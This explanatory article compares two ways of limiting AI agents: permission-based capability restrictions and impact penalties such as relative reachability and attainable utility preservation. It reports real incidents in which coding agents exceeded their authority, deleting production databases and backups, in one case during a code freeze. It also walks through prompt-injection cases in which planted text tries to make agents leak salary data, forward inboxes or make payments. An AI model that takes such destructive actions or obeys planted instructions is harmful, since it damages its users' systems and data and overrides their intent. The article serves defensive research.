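# Limiting what an AI agent can do versus penalizing what it changes

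## What are the two ways of keeping an agent's impact low?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action, in pursuit of an objective its designers gave it. The surroundings may be a room for a robot, or a company's files and servers for a language model that writes and runs code. Designers rarely include everything they care about in the objective, so an agent can pursue it competently and still do damage.

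Designers try to keep that damage small in two ways. A *capability restriction* limits the actions and resources open to the agent and is enforced from outside it. For example, the operating system may refuse the agent write access to a folder, or the agent may run in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that confines the effects of its actions. An *impact penalty* reduces the agent's reward in proportion to a measure of how much it changes its environment. Restrictions come from computer security, where engineers were building them into shared computers by the 1970s. Penalties came much later, from machine learning research.

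### Indifference to whatever the reward omits

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designers reward the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. Breaking the vase doesn't lower its reward, so even a tiny gain in speed is enough to make it take the direct route. The designers could subtract reward for a broken vase, but the robot could also scrape the walls or short out an electrical socket, and in a large environment nobody can list every such thing in advance. The paper compares this to the *frame problem*, an old difficulty in AI about how to state efficiently what an action leaves unchanged.

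The broken vase is a *side effect*, a change the agent causes that its task did not require. The reward for moving the box is a *misspecified objective*, a reward function that leaves out or misstates something its designers care about. Misspecification can also lead to what Amodei and colleagues class as reward hacking, where an agent collects the reward without doing the job. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might disable its own camera. Impact penalties target a different failure, where the robot moves the box properly but breaks something on the way. Amodei and colleagues grant that an agent need not avoid a side effect that everybody likes, but they expect side effects to be harmful on average because the existing state of a room or an office tends to reflect what people want.

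Coding agents have since caused real losses. In April 2026, an agent running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, and attributes the error to a misread routine task. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that a man named Crane, who had been using the agent, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The hosting company, Railway, let a single call wipe a storage volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach from one environment into another.

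Fortune (2026) describes a similar loss. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, when it began destroying the live site and a database holding years of course data. He later recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent on the coding platform Replit had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a "code and action freeze". The freeze was supposed to rule out any change to live systems, but it evidently did not remove the agent's ability to make changes.

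In the vase example, the robot can know that the vase is in its way and break it out of indifference, but in these incidents mistaken beliefs were part of the cause. In Grigorev's case, a setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the tool to mix up the real system and the one that was safe to delete. The PocketOS agent, when questioned, wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. An agent's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence, but this one fits the rest of the story. The difference matters for the choice of method because an agent that mistakes a live database for a scratch copy will also predict that deleting it has little impact, so a penalty computed from that prediction would be small. A missing permission would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent believed.

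### The vocabulary of decision processes

Research on impact penalties usually models the agent and its surroundings as a *Markov decision process*. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, and Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, both start from it. The model has five parts:

- a set S of states, where each state is a full description of the situation (where the robot, the box and the vase are, and whether the vase is whole);
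- a set A of actions;
- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state once the agent takes a given action in a given state;
- a reward function R, which assigns a number R(s, a) to taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

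Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 on arrival, the route through the vase takes four steps, and the detour takes six. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward on the nth step is multiplied by γ to the power n − 1. The direct route is then worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the detour 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Neither value takes the vase into account, so the robot chooses the direct route and walks through it.

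Two more quantities recur in this literature. The *optimal value* V(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can expect to collect starting from state s. The *action value* Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it takes action a first and behaves optimally afterward:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (expected V of the next state), where V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a in A.

Both depend on the reward function. Turner and colleagues define an agent's *attainable utility* for another reward function as what V would be if the agent pursued that function instead, with the same states, actions and discount factor. It measures what the agent could achieve, whether or not it ever tries.

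Finally, the *no-op* is the action of doing nothing for one time step. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. Describing what an agent changed requires a baseline, and the no-op is one natural choice.

### Shrinking the actions or changing the reward

In this notation the two approaches alter different parts of the model.

- **Capability restriction:** the agent still maximizes R, but it chooses from a smaller set A′ inside A.
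- **Impact penalty:** the agent still chooses from all of A, but it maximizes R(s, a) − λ · impact(s, a).

The *penalty weight* λ is a number, zero or greater, that sets how heavily impact counts against task reward.

With the restriction, if the designers remove the step into the vase's square, the detour becomes the best remaining route and the robot takes it, even though R is as flawed as before. They could get the same result without knowing about the vase by allowing only actions that keep the robot inside a marked lane, which would protect everything outside the lane from its wheels. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives a software example in which a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers keep code and track problems. For this task, A′ should contain only opening issue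 745 and writing in its comment box, with no other actions in GitLab or the user's browser session.

Restricting the agent from A to the smaller set A′ either lowers V or leaves it unchanged, because the largest value over a subset can't exceed the largest value over the full set. This holds for every reward function, including the one the designers should have written.

The second approach penalizes impact, with a weight λ. If breaking the vase counts as an impact of 1, penalized once on the second step, the direct route is worth about 0.73 − 0.9λ and the detour is still worth 0.59. The robot therefore goes around once λ exceeds roughly 0.15. Krakovna and colleagues compare the vase with an omelette, which no agent can make without breaking eggs. If the omelette also takes four steps, with a reward of 1 at the end and an impact of 1 on the second step, but has no detour, making it beats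 doing nothing as long as λ stays below about 0.81. With any weight between 0.15 and 0.81, the agent spares the vase and makes the omelette, although nobody told it which kind of breakage was acceptable, because it breaks things only when doing so earns enough extra reward to outweigh the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a hard constraint because a rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would forbid making the omelette, however much reward it carried. But a penalty leaves the destructive action available, and the agent will take it whenever the task reward is large enough. Designers also have to choose λ without the exact numbers given in the kitchen example. Turner and colleagues suggest interpreting λ, loosely, as the designers' belief about how badly they may have misspecified R.

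Turner and colleagues also explain why it matters that an agent avoid damage even if its designers can correct a bad reward function once they see the results. They treat design as a game of several rounds, in which the designers supply a reward function, watch the agent optimize it, and revise it. A robot that goes to the wrong part of the factory wastes one round, but one that breaks the factory's expensive equipment spoils all the later rounds, because the corrected reward function may depend on that equipment. An agent that stays able to pursue many different objectives has a good chance of staying able to pursue the right one.

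For language-model agents, the two approaches also differ in the kind of guarantee they can give. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, whose probability of holding varies with the input and its context. An impact penalty applied through training would have the same limit. A restriction outside the model can give a deterministic guarantee, provided it was written to block the right actions.

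### Three meanings of "capability"

The word "capability" can be confusing here because it has three meanings. In most writing about AI it means skill, as when a new model can solve harder mathematics problems. It can also mean authority, or what the agent's surroundings allow it to do. In computer security, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines it as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object named on it.

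All three have a counterpart in the PocketOS incident. Deleting a storage volume took very little skill, but the agent had a great deal of authority because the hosting company would delete the volume on request. A token gave the agent that authority, much as a capability does in the security engineer's sense.

A capability restriction limits an agent's authority but not its skill, just as a programmer without a password can still program. The unit of authority is the *permission*, or privilege, which is an authorized operation on a resource, such as reading one file or writing to one folder. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same distinction in different terms, treating limits on an agent's affordances (the actions open to it), limits on its intelligence and the removal of its goal-directedness as separate measures. It argues that eliminating any one of the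 properties that make up agency would be enough to mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk. An impact penalty eliminates none of these properties. It changes the agent's goal but leaves its skill, affordances and goal-directedness as they were.

### Where the two ideas came from

The restriction approach grew out of the first computers that many people shared. In Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example, a reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his flights, and the computer has to enforce the difference. Their 1975 paper lists eight design principles, which *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces to five that Saltzer drew from experience in a 1974 article about Multics, an early shared system. One of the eight is *least privilege*, the rule that a program or user should hold only the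 permissions its current task needs.

Saltzer and Schroeder had already faced the difficulty that Amodei and colleagues later illustrated with the vase. Preventing all unauthorized use is, in their words, "a negative kind of requirement", and proving that a system meets it would require anticipating every possible threat. They proposed denying access by default and having designers list what they permit. An impact penalty instead replaces the endless list of things to prevent with a general measure of change.

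In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished *capability control*, which restricts what an AI can do, from *motivation selection*, which shapes what it wants to do. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) lists his examples in a table. The capability control methods are boxing (physical or informational containment), incentives, stunting (inferior hardware or data) and tripwires that shut the system down. Motivation selection includes directly specified rules and "domesticity", which Bostrom describes as designing a motivation system "to severely limit the scope of the agent's ambitions and activities" (quoted in *Superintelligence Safety*, 2019).

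Capability restrictions correspond to boxing, and impact penalties fit best under domesticity. These two approaches only partly match Bostrom's two classes. Stunting reduces an AI's skill, which capability restrictions leave unchanged, and incentive methods rely on the AI's dependence on reward, even though Bostrom classifies them as capability control.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A procedure that could make this judgment for every program and input would also solve the halting problem (determining whether an arbitrary program ever finishes), which is impossible. The proof rules out a perfect judge of harm, but restricting what an agent can do doesn't require one. Withholding permission to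 delete files takes no prediction about which deletions would hurt someone, though it also blocks the harmless ones.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues moved the discussion from superintelligence to ordinary machine learning. Besides a penalty on change, they proposed giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact, and they considered penalizing influence itself. For instance, they would prefer that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't intend to use the water there. A security engineer would object for much the same reason, and would keep the robot out of the room.

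## How do permissions and sandboxes limit an agent, and what do they guarantee?

Keeping an agent out of a folder or a bank account requires a rule for which requests to allow and a mechanism that applies the rule to every request. Computer security researchers designed such rules and mechanisms for ordinary programs, and engineers now apply them to language-model agents.

### Least privilege and the checker

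Saltzer and Schroeder (1975, reprinted in Levchenko's *Principles*, 2017) argued for least privilege mainly because holding few permissions limits the damage from "an accident or error". The principle therefore applies to an agent with a mistaken objective as well as to a hostile one. It also shortens investigations, because auditors need to examine only the few programs that held a misused privilege.

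Two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles concern enforcement. *Complete mediation* requires the system to check every access to every object. They were wary of designs that save time by remembering an earlier check, since the result goes out of date when someone's authority changes. *Fail-safe defaults* means denying access by default, which they argued makes mistakes easier to notice. If an engineer forgets to permit something, the system refuses a legitimate request and somebody soon finds out, whereas if the system only blocks a list of forbidden things, normal use may never reveal that one is missing.

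Together, these principles call for a component that sits between the agent and its resources and allows or refuses each request. Security engineers call it a reference monitor, a policy enforcement point, or simply a checker. It shouldn't be a language model because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, even a model that refuses 99% of unauthorized requests leaves an attacker the other 1% to exploit.

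In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) give another reason to keep the checker outside the model. Training can lead to reward hacking, so an agent's own objective is a poor guide to what its user has authorized. They still value training as a first filter because it makes models propose unauthorized actions less often.

### Lists, tokens, expiry and isolation

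A checker needs a record of who may do what. An *access control list* keeps this record with the resource and lists the users and programs that may use it. In a ticket-based system, each program instead holds unforgeable tickets, which security engineers call capabilities, for the resources it may use. An owner can withdraw access by deleting a name from the list, but withdrawing a ticket requires finding it or making it invalid.

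Agents mostly use tokens to access services. The simplest token is an API key, a secret string that gives access to whoever presents it, so the service can't distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one. OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one program act on a user's account in another, limits a token to certain "scopes", such as sending email. Surapani and colleagues note that an ordinary scope doesn't specify the recipient or the task.

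A token that an agent keeps between tasks gives it *standing authority*, meaning permissions it holds before it acts, whether or not it uses them. Credentials that expire reduce this authority. Microsoft's security guidance recommends giving each agent a stable identity with a minimal role, adding privileges only for the duration of a specific workflow, and removing them automatically afterward. It warns that temporary access with no expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

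A sandbox is a coarser control that isolates a program by limiting the files, network connections and processes it can access. It can stop a command that would wipe the disk, but it has no information about whether an email serves the user's task.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentSandbox, a design that isolates parts of the agent from one another. A persistent agent keeps the user's profile and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, the system starts a temporary agent, gives it only the data the task needs, and shuts it down afterward. A firewall with fixed rules checks every message during the task. If a compromised flight-search tool sends the temporary agent an instruction to pay an attacker $500, the instruction can't carry over to later tasks.

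### One tool call, from request to refusal

A language model acts on the world through *tool calls*, pieces of structured text that name a function and its arguments. Other software executes the call, which gives a checker the chance to refuse it first. Surapani and colleagues work through an example with a calendar assistant:

1. A user asks the assistant to summarize the week's meetings. The system gives it permission to read that week's calendar, and no permission to write or send anything.
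2. The assistant calls the calendar tool. The call falls within its permissions, so the checker allows it.
3. The calendar returns the invitations. One of them contains a sentence asking for the user's salary information to go to an outside email address. The system labels the returned text as untrusted.
4. The assistant treats the sentence as an instruction and calls the human resources system to look up the salary. The checker finds no permission for that system and refuses.
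5. The assistant tries to send an email to the outside address. The checker refuses again, because the user never delegated the authority to send and because untrusted text prompted the call.
6. The checker logs the request, the rule it matched and the outcome. The user can then confirm the refusal, approve the call once or narrow its scope.

Planting instructions in material that an agent will read is called *indirect prompt injection*. It is a new form of the *confused deputy*, an old security problem in which someone tricks a program into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Neither refusal depended on recognizing the planted sentence as malicious. The checker would also have refused if a flaw in the assistant's own objective had led it to request the salary, because the human resources system was outside the assistant's permissions.

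The outcome depends on where the checker is placed. A checker next to the model receives the tool's name and arguments, but a sub-agent can bypass it by calling the email tool through another route. Placing the checker at the email service covers every route, but there it receives only a valid token and an outside recipient, so it must either refuse all outside mail or allow this message. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend layering several checkers.

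### What the checker guarantees

The guarantee can be stated in the notation of decision processes. Let A′ be the set of permitted actions and s the current state. Let Reach(s, A′) be the set of all states that some sequence of permitted actions could lead to, including through the reactions of other people and programs. If every route from the agent to the world passes through the checker, the agent can't bring about any state outside this set. So for any measure of harm,

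harm of the actual outcome ≤ greatest harm of any state in Reach(s, A′).

This bound doesn't depend on the agent's reward function, so it is the same for a well-designed agent, a mistaken one and a hostile one. It doesn't depend on the agent's skill either, because the right-hand side already covers the most damaging use of the permitted actions. Removing an action from A′ can shrink the reachable set but never enlarge it.

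The bound on harm can still be very high. For example, an agent permitted to make unlimited payments from an account can empty it. The guarantee also depends on three assumptions.

Every action an agent takes on the outside world must pass through the checker. This is difficult for browser agents, which act through clicks and keystrokes, because a rule about deleting a repository is hard to apply to individual clicks and keystrokes. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system, ceLLMate, that instead checks the messages the browser exchanges with web servers, where the deletion has a recognizable form. Forgotten credentials are another gap. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) explicitly excludes from its security claims any credential or channel missing from the declared deployment.

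**Correct rules.** Whoever writes the rules must know what each permitted action can do. In the PocketOS incident, permission to delete the volume holding the live data was in effect permission to delete the backups too. Rules can also go out of date. If a tool's behavior changes while its description stays the same, or if a server adds new tools, the agent may become able to do things that no one decided to allow.

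An agent's permissions have to be revoked as soon as the reason for them ends. Surapani and colleagues note that a call may be valid as the first step of a task and invalid as the fiftieth, and that a token can remain valid after the task that justified it has ended. An expiry time limits how long the token can be misused, but it doesn't depend on the state of the task.

### Five levels of narrowing

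Because the bound depends on what the permitted actions can reach, designers have reason to define those actions finely. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which they can do so, and an email assistant illustrates each:

- **Tool list:** the assistant can use the inbox but has no payment tool.
- **Single call:** it can send mail only at the step where the task requires it.
- **Arguments:** it can send mail only to a named recipient.
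- **Data returned:** the inbox tool removes account numbers before the text reaches the model.
- **Delegation:** a sub-agent that summarizes messages can't send them.

Controls at the other levels can fail if delegation isn't controlled too. In another of their examples, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message requests a payment. The agent forwards the payment request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit, and the sub-agent presents a valid credential to the payment service. The service can verify the caller's identity, but it has no way to check that the user only asked for a summary.

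### Harmless permissions that are dangerous together

Suppose one permission lets an agent read a private file and another lets it send mail to outsiders. An agent with only one of these permissions can't send the file out, but an agent with both can email it to a stranger. Two permissions together can let an agent reach states that it couldn't reach with either one alone, so a reviewer who approves permissions one at a time can underestimate the worst outcome.

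Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of this happening on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The attack needed private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside, a combination sometimes called the "lethal trifecta". Microsoft similarly warns in its guidance that an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository can correlate data and take actions that nobody authorized as a whole, even though each connection may look low-risk.

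A checker can refuse to let an agent have all three ingredients in the same session. Parkinson and colleagues propose such a rule, and they count an ingredient as present even after the agent has given up the permission behind it, because private data stays in the model's context once the agent has read it. They acknowledge that the rule only approximates tracking the information itself. It depends on the system wiping the agent's context and memory at the end of the session, and it can't track data that the agent has passed to an unrelated party.

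Information is harder to control when an agent can combine it. An assistant with access to a calendar, locations and contacts may infer a relationship that it couldn't infer from any one of them alone. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanism and found none that fully limits this kind of inference. Only two partially limit it, one that tracks how information flows between tools and one that records where the information came from.

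Permissions can also combine across agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, notes that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve another agent's access to it. He proposes drawing an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. In either case, their combined permissions must also span enough of the organization to pass a threshold set by its security staff. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the actions of every agent it can reach along the arrows. The measure is deliberately pessimistic, since an arrow means only that the first agent could influence the second, not that the second would comply. Parisel illustrates the measure with a constructed example, so its usefulness in a real organization remains to be shown.

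### Fixed permissions and changing tasks

A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. A general-purpose agent's purpose depends on what the user types and may change with the next message. In Christodorescu and colleagues' GitLab example, the user asks the agent to comment on an issue and then to summarize it. The second task doesn't need write permission. The system could clear the agent's context and work out new permissions from the start, which is secure but discards what the agent has learned.

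People often grant an agent enough authority for every task they might assign. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools. If a narrower token provided just those two, the assistant would fail at the user's next task, repairing a build, which requires writing code.

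Excess permissions were common before AI agents arrived. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms, which found that user and program identities used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study which found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated scripts) had more permissions than they needed. Neither figure is specific to AI agents. Some unused permissions exist for emergencies, but each one adds to what a misdirected agent could reach.

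The alternative is to start with narrow permissions and have the agent ask for more. Parkinson and colleagues report that, according to one vendor, users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, and they argue that users are likely to approve broad increases in permissions just to make progress. At that approval rate, prompts seldom stop the agent, and how much protection they give depends on whether the 7% that users refused included the dangerous requests. The rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because careful users would also approve most prompts if most requests were sensible.

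### Permissions that change during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name, meant to keep permissions narrow without asking the user about every change. A language model writes rules from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent works. The rules specify which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and ordinary software checks each call against them. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

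In the running example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has sent by email. At first, the rules only let the agent search for that email. The agent finds that the tasks are to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. So the model proposes adding permission to read emails, look up the account and post messages. Once the agent has found the account name, the model narrows the posting rule to that account. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker.

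Progent has to treat the useful additions differently from the one the attacker wants, even though both originate in emails the agent has read. It does so by comparing the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules P allow, Progent applies proposed new rules P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

that is, when the new rules allow nothing that the old ones did not. A solver (a program that settles such logical questions) makes the comparison, and any expansion needs explicit approval. So even if the planted instruction fools the model into proposing permission to forward the inbox, that permission can't take effect unnoticed. If the approver declines it, Progent blocks the forwarding call and returns an error message that tells the agent to continue with the original task. Shi and colleagues call this property *monotonic confinement*, because the permitted set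 can only shrink between approvals.

The solver identifies expansions but can't determine which are legitimate. In the example, permission to read emails and permission to forward the inbox both count as expansions, so a person or a preset rule has to decide which to allow. In tests of Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted instructions, only 6% of updates needed approval.

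On the same benchmark, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These main tests used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, both as the agent and to write the rules. Shi and colleagues set the approver to accept every expansion, to simulate a user who approves anything, so the solver's comparison never blocked an update. The low attack rates therefore came from the quality of the rules the model wrote. This is good evidence that a model can write tight rules, but it is a statistical result, without the guarantee that the solver provides when someone reviews the expansions.

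*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a related objection: malicious text in a tool's output may cause Progent's updates to loosen the rules. The solver guards against this only if the approver sometimes refuses. The paper also notes that Progent does nothing about attacks on the agent's text output, since it checks only tool calls. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to favor one of several valid products.

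Shi and colleagues report that, with Progent, the agent maintained its success rate on legitimate tasks in both benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues report that AgentSandbox kept its agents' usefulness high. Both claims come from the systems' own designers. Progent's AgentDojo tests also favored task completion, because the approver never refused an expansion of permissions that a task needed and a general rule let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools at any time.

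The initial rules alone had already reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5% while maintaining the success rate. This suggests that for most of the benchmark's tasks, the original request revealed nearly all the authority the agent needed, so AgentDojo may be a mild test of the problem Progent was built to solve. Alice's to-do list is a harder case, because an approver that refused every expansion of the agent's permissions would keep the attacker from getting the inbox but would also prevent the agent from reading the emails it had to summarize.

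## How do relative reachability and attainable utility preservation penalize change?

A checker needs rules about particular tools and resources. An impact penalty needs only a number for how much the agent has changed, and Krakovna and colleagues showed that two separate choices determine it. Designers first pick a baseline, the state with which to compare the current one. Then they pick a deviation measure, a formula for how far the current state is from the baseline. If s′ is the baseline at the next time step and d is the deviation measure, the agent receives at each step

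R(s, a) − λ · d(next state; s′).

A poor choice of either part can lead an agent to do damage that it wouldn't have done with no penalty at all.

### Choosing a baseline

The obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tried it in a *gridworld*, a small simulated room divided into squares, laid out as a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt moves a dish of sushi one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which it can do equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way.

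Once the person has eaten the sushi, nothing can restore the starting state, so the meal counts as a deviation and the baseline penalizes the agent. The agent avoids the penalty by removing the dish, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*. An agent with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time because it had nothing to gain by touching it. Turner and colleagues add that the starting-state baseline can even penalize an agent because a clock's hands have moved.

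The *inaction baseline* removes this fault. It is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would still have eaten the sushi in that case, so the agent receives no penalty for the meal.

But the inaction baseline has its own fault, which appears in a second gridworld. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent receives a penalty for it at every remaining step of the 20-step episode. After collecting the reward, the agent can stop the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt to break. Undoing its own good work to get closer to the baseline is called *offsetting*.

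Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to prevent this. It compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing instead of the last one. The agent receives one penalty for rescuing the vase, at the moment of the rescue. After that, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so putting it back would only add another penalty.

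Comparing one step at a time can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent puts a vase *on* the belt. One step later, the vase is still whole. When it breaks a few steps after that, doing nothing on the last step would not have saved it, so the vase is also broken in the baseline and the agent is never penalized for the breakage.

The remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a simulation of what would follow if the agent did nothing from now on. The designers run one rollout from the current state and one from the baseline state, and then compare the two futures. In the first future the vase breaks and in the second it doesn't. Turner and colleagues compare the rollouts at a single later moment, which leaves out anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over the whole future. If V(s) is the value of a state and I(s) is the state that follows s when the agent does nothing,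 the rollout value is

(1 − γ) · [V(s) + γ · V(I(s)) + γ² · V(I(I(s))) + …].

The weights add up to 1, and earlier moments have larger weights. Both versions require a model that predicts what happens when the agent does nothing, and Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model.

Turner and colleagues interpret the three baselines as different assumptions about why the world suits the people in it. The starting-state baseline fits a room that someone has already arranged well. The inaction baseline fits a situation that processes already under way will arrange well. The stepwise baseline fits a situation that people keep rearranging in response to what the agent does, and this is the closest of the three to a workplace. The stepwise baseline also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which isn't true for the driver of a moving car.

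### Why distance from the baseline isn't enough

With a baseline chosen, designers still have to measure how far the agent has moved from it. Older work on safe exploration often asked whether the agent could get back. Let ρ(x → y) be the *reachability* of state y from state x, defined as

ρ(x → y) = the largest expected value of γᵣᴺ over all policies,

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor for reachability, at most 1. If γᵣ is 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.97, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γᵣ is exactly 1, the number of steps stops mattering, and reachability is just the highest probability of ever getting there.

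The *unreachability* measure is 1 − ρ(s → s′), or how hard it is to get back from the current state s to the baseline s′. Krakovna and colleagues use a gridworld from an earlier test suite to show where this measure fails. In the gridworld, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can push it back later.

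Yet the agent can't restore the original state exactly after either push. If it pushes the box right and then back, it ends up standing on the other side of the box. The reachability of the baseline is therefore 0 in both cases and the penalty is at its maximum of 1, so the agent has no reason to choose the longer route. For the same reason, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than the penalty for breaking one.

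*Relative reachability* looks at every state, and not only at the baseline. It is the average loss of reachability that the agent has caused:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(ρ(s′ → y) − ρ(s → y), 0),

where the sum runs over all states y and |S| is the number of states. The "max" discards any state that has become easier to reach, so only losses count.

Suppose the box world had 100 states and γᵣ was 1. If pushing the box into the corner put 60 states out of reach and pushing it right put 10 out of reach, the penalties would be 0.6λ and 0.1λ. Each move reduces the agent's reward by 1. If the safe route is two moves longer and each penalty is applied once, the agent will take that route when λ is above 4, because the 0.5λ it saves in penalties is then greater than the 2 it loses to the extra moves.

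Krakovna and colleagues then tested the deviation measures, including a version of attainable utility, with each baseline, training every agent for 10,000 episodes and averaging over 20 random seeds. In the box world, unreachability failed with all three baselines, while relative reachability and attainable utility came close to the best possible score. In the sushi world, the starting-state baseline led to interference under both of these measures, but they worked well with the other two baselines. Unreachability caused no interference there, but only because its penalty was at the maximum whatever the agent did and so didn't affect the agent's choices.

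Offsetting depended on discounting as well as on the baseline. With the inaction baseline, discounted relative reachability led the agent to put the vase back. With γᵣ at 1, the agent didn't put it back, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty. With the stepwise baseline, the agent didn't offset in any version.

These scores are best cases, because the experimenters tried eight values of λ from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty in each world and kept the one that did best on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. A designer who had that measure in practice could use it as the reward function. The experiments are still good evidence about the faults, since a combination that fails at all eight values probably fails because of its design.

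### From states to objectives

States matter to people mostly for what can be done in them. Turner and colleagues therefore replaced the list of states with a list of auxiliary reward functions, which the agent is never asked to pursue. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) penalizes the agent for changing how well it could pursue them. Writing ∅ for the no-op and Qᵢ for the action value under the ith auxiliary function, they define

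PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary functions. If it does nothing, it could later collect 10 under the first and 6 under the second. After some action, it could collect 4 and 9 instead. The penalty is the sum of the two changes, 6 + 3 = 9, and the scale is 10 + 6 = 16, so the ratio is about 0.56. With λ at 0.67, the action reduces the agent's task reward by about 0.38.

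AUP divides the penalty by SCALE because the size of an auxiliary reward is arbitrary. Multiplying a reward function by ten doesn't change which behavior is best, but without this division it would multiply the penalty by ten. SCALE as defined here works only if the auxiliary rewards are positive. Turner and colleagues also let designers divide by the penalty of some mild action. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a blog post with a more elaborate version of AUP, suggests spending a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip as the mild action.

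An agent learns the auxiliary values by the same trial-and-error method it uses for its main task. The auxiliary functions needn't resemble anything the designers care about, and in the main experiments they were random numbers assigned to states. Using such functions works only if the ability to pursue one objective tends to go along with the ability to pursue others, which Turner and colleagues argue is often true. For example, spilled paint gets in the way of every objective that involves a clean factory floor.

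Krakovna and colleagues write both measures as a weighted sum of differences in value between the baseline and the current state. The values are reachabilities of states in relative reachability and attainable utilities of reward functions in AUP. AUP becomes relative reachability if designers create one auxiliary reward function for each state, worth 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, and penalize only losses.

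They would also have to make sure the agent can collect each reward only once per episode. An agent that could stay in a state and collect 1 at every step would accumulate 100 with a discount factor of 0.99, whereas reachability never exceeds 1. Turner and colleagues dealt with this in their experiments by capping the values at 1.

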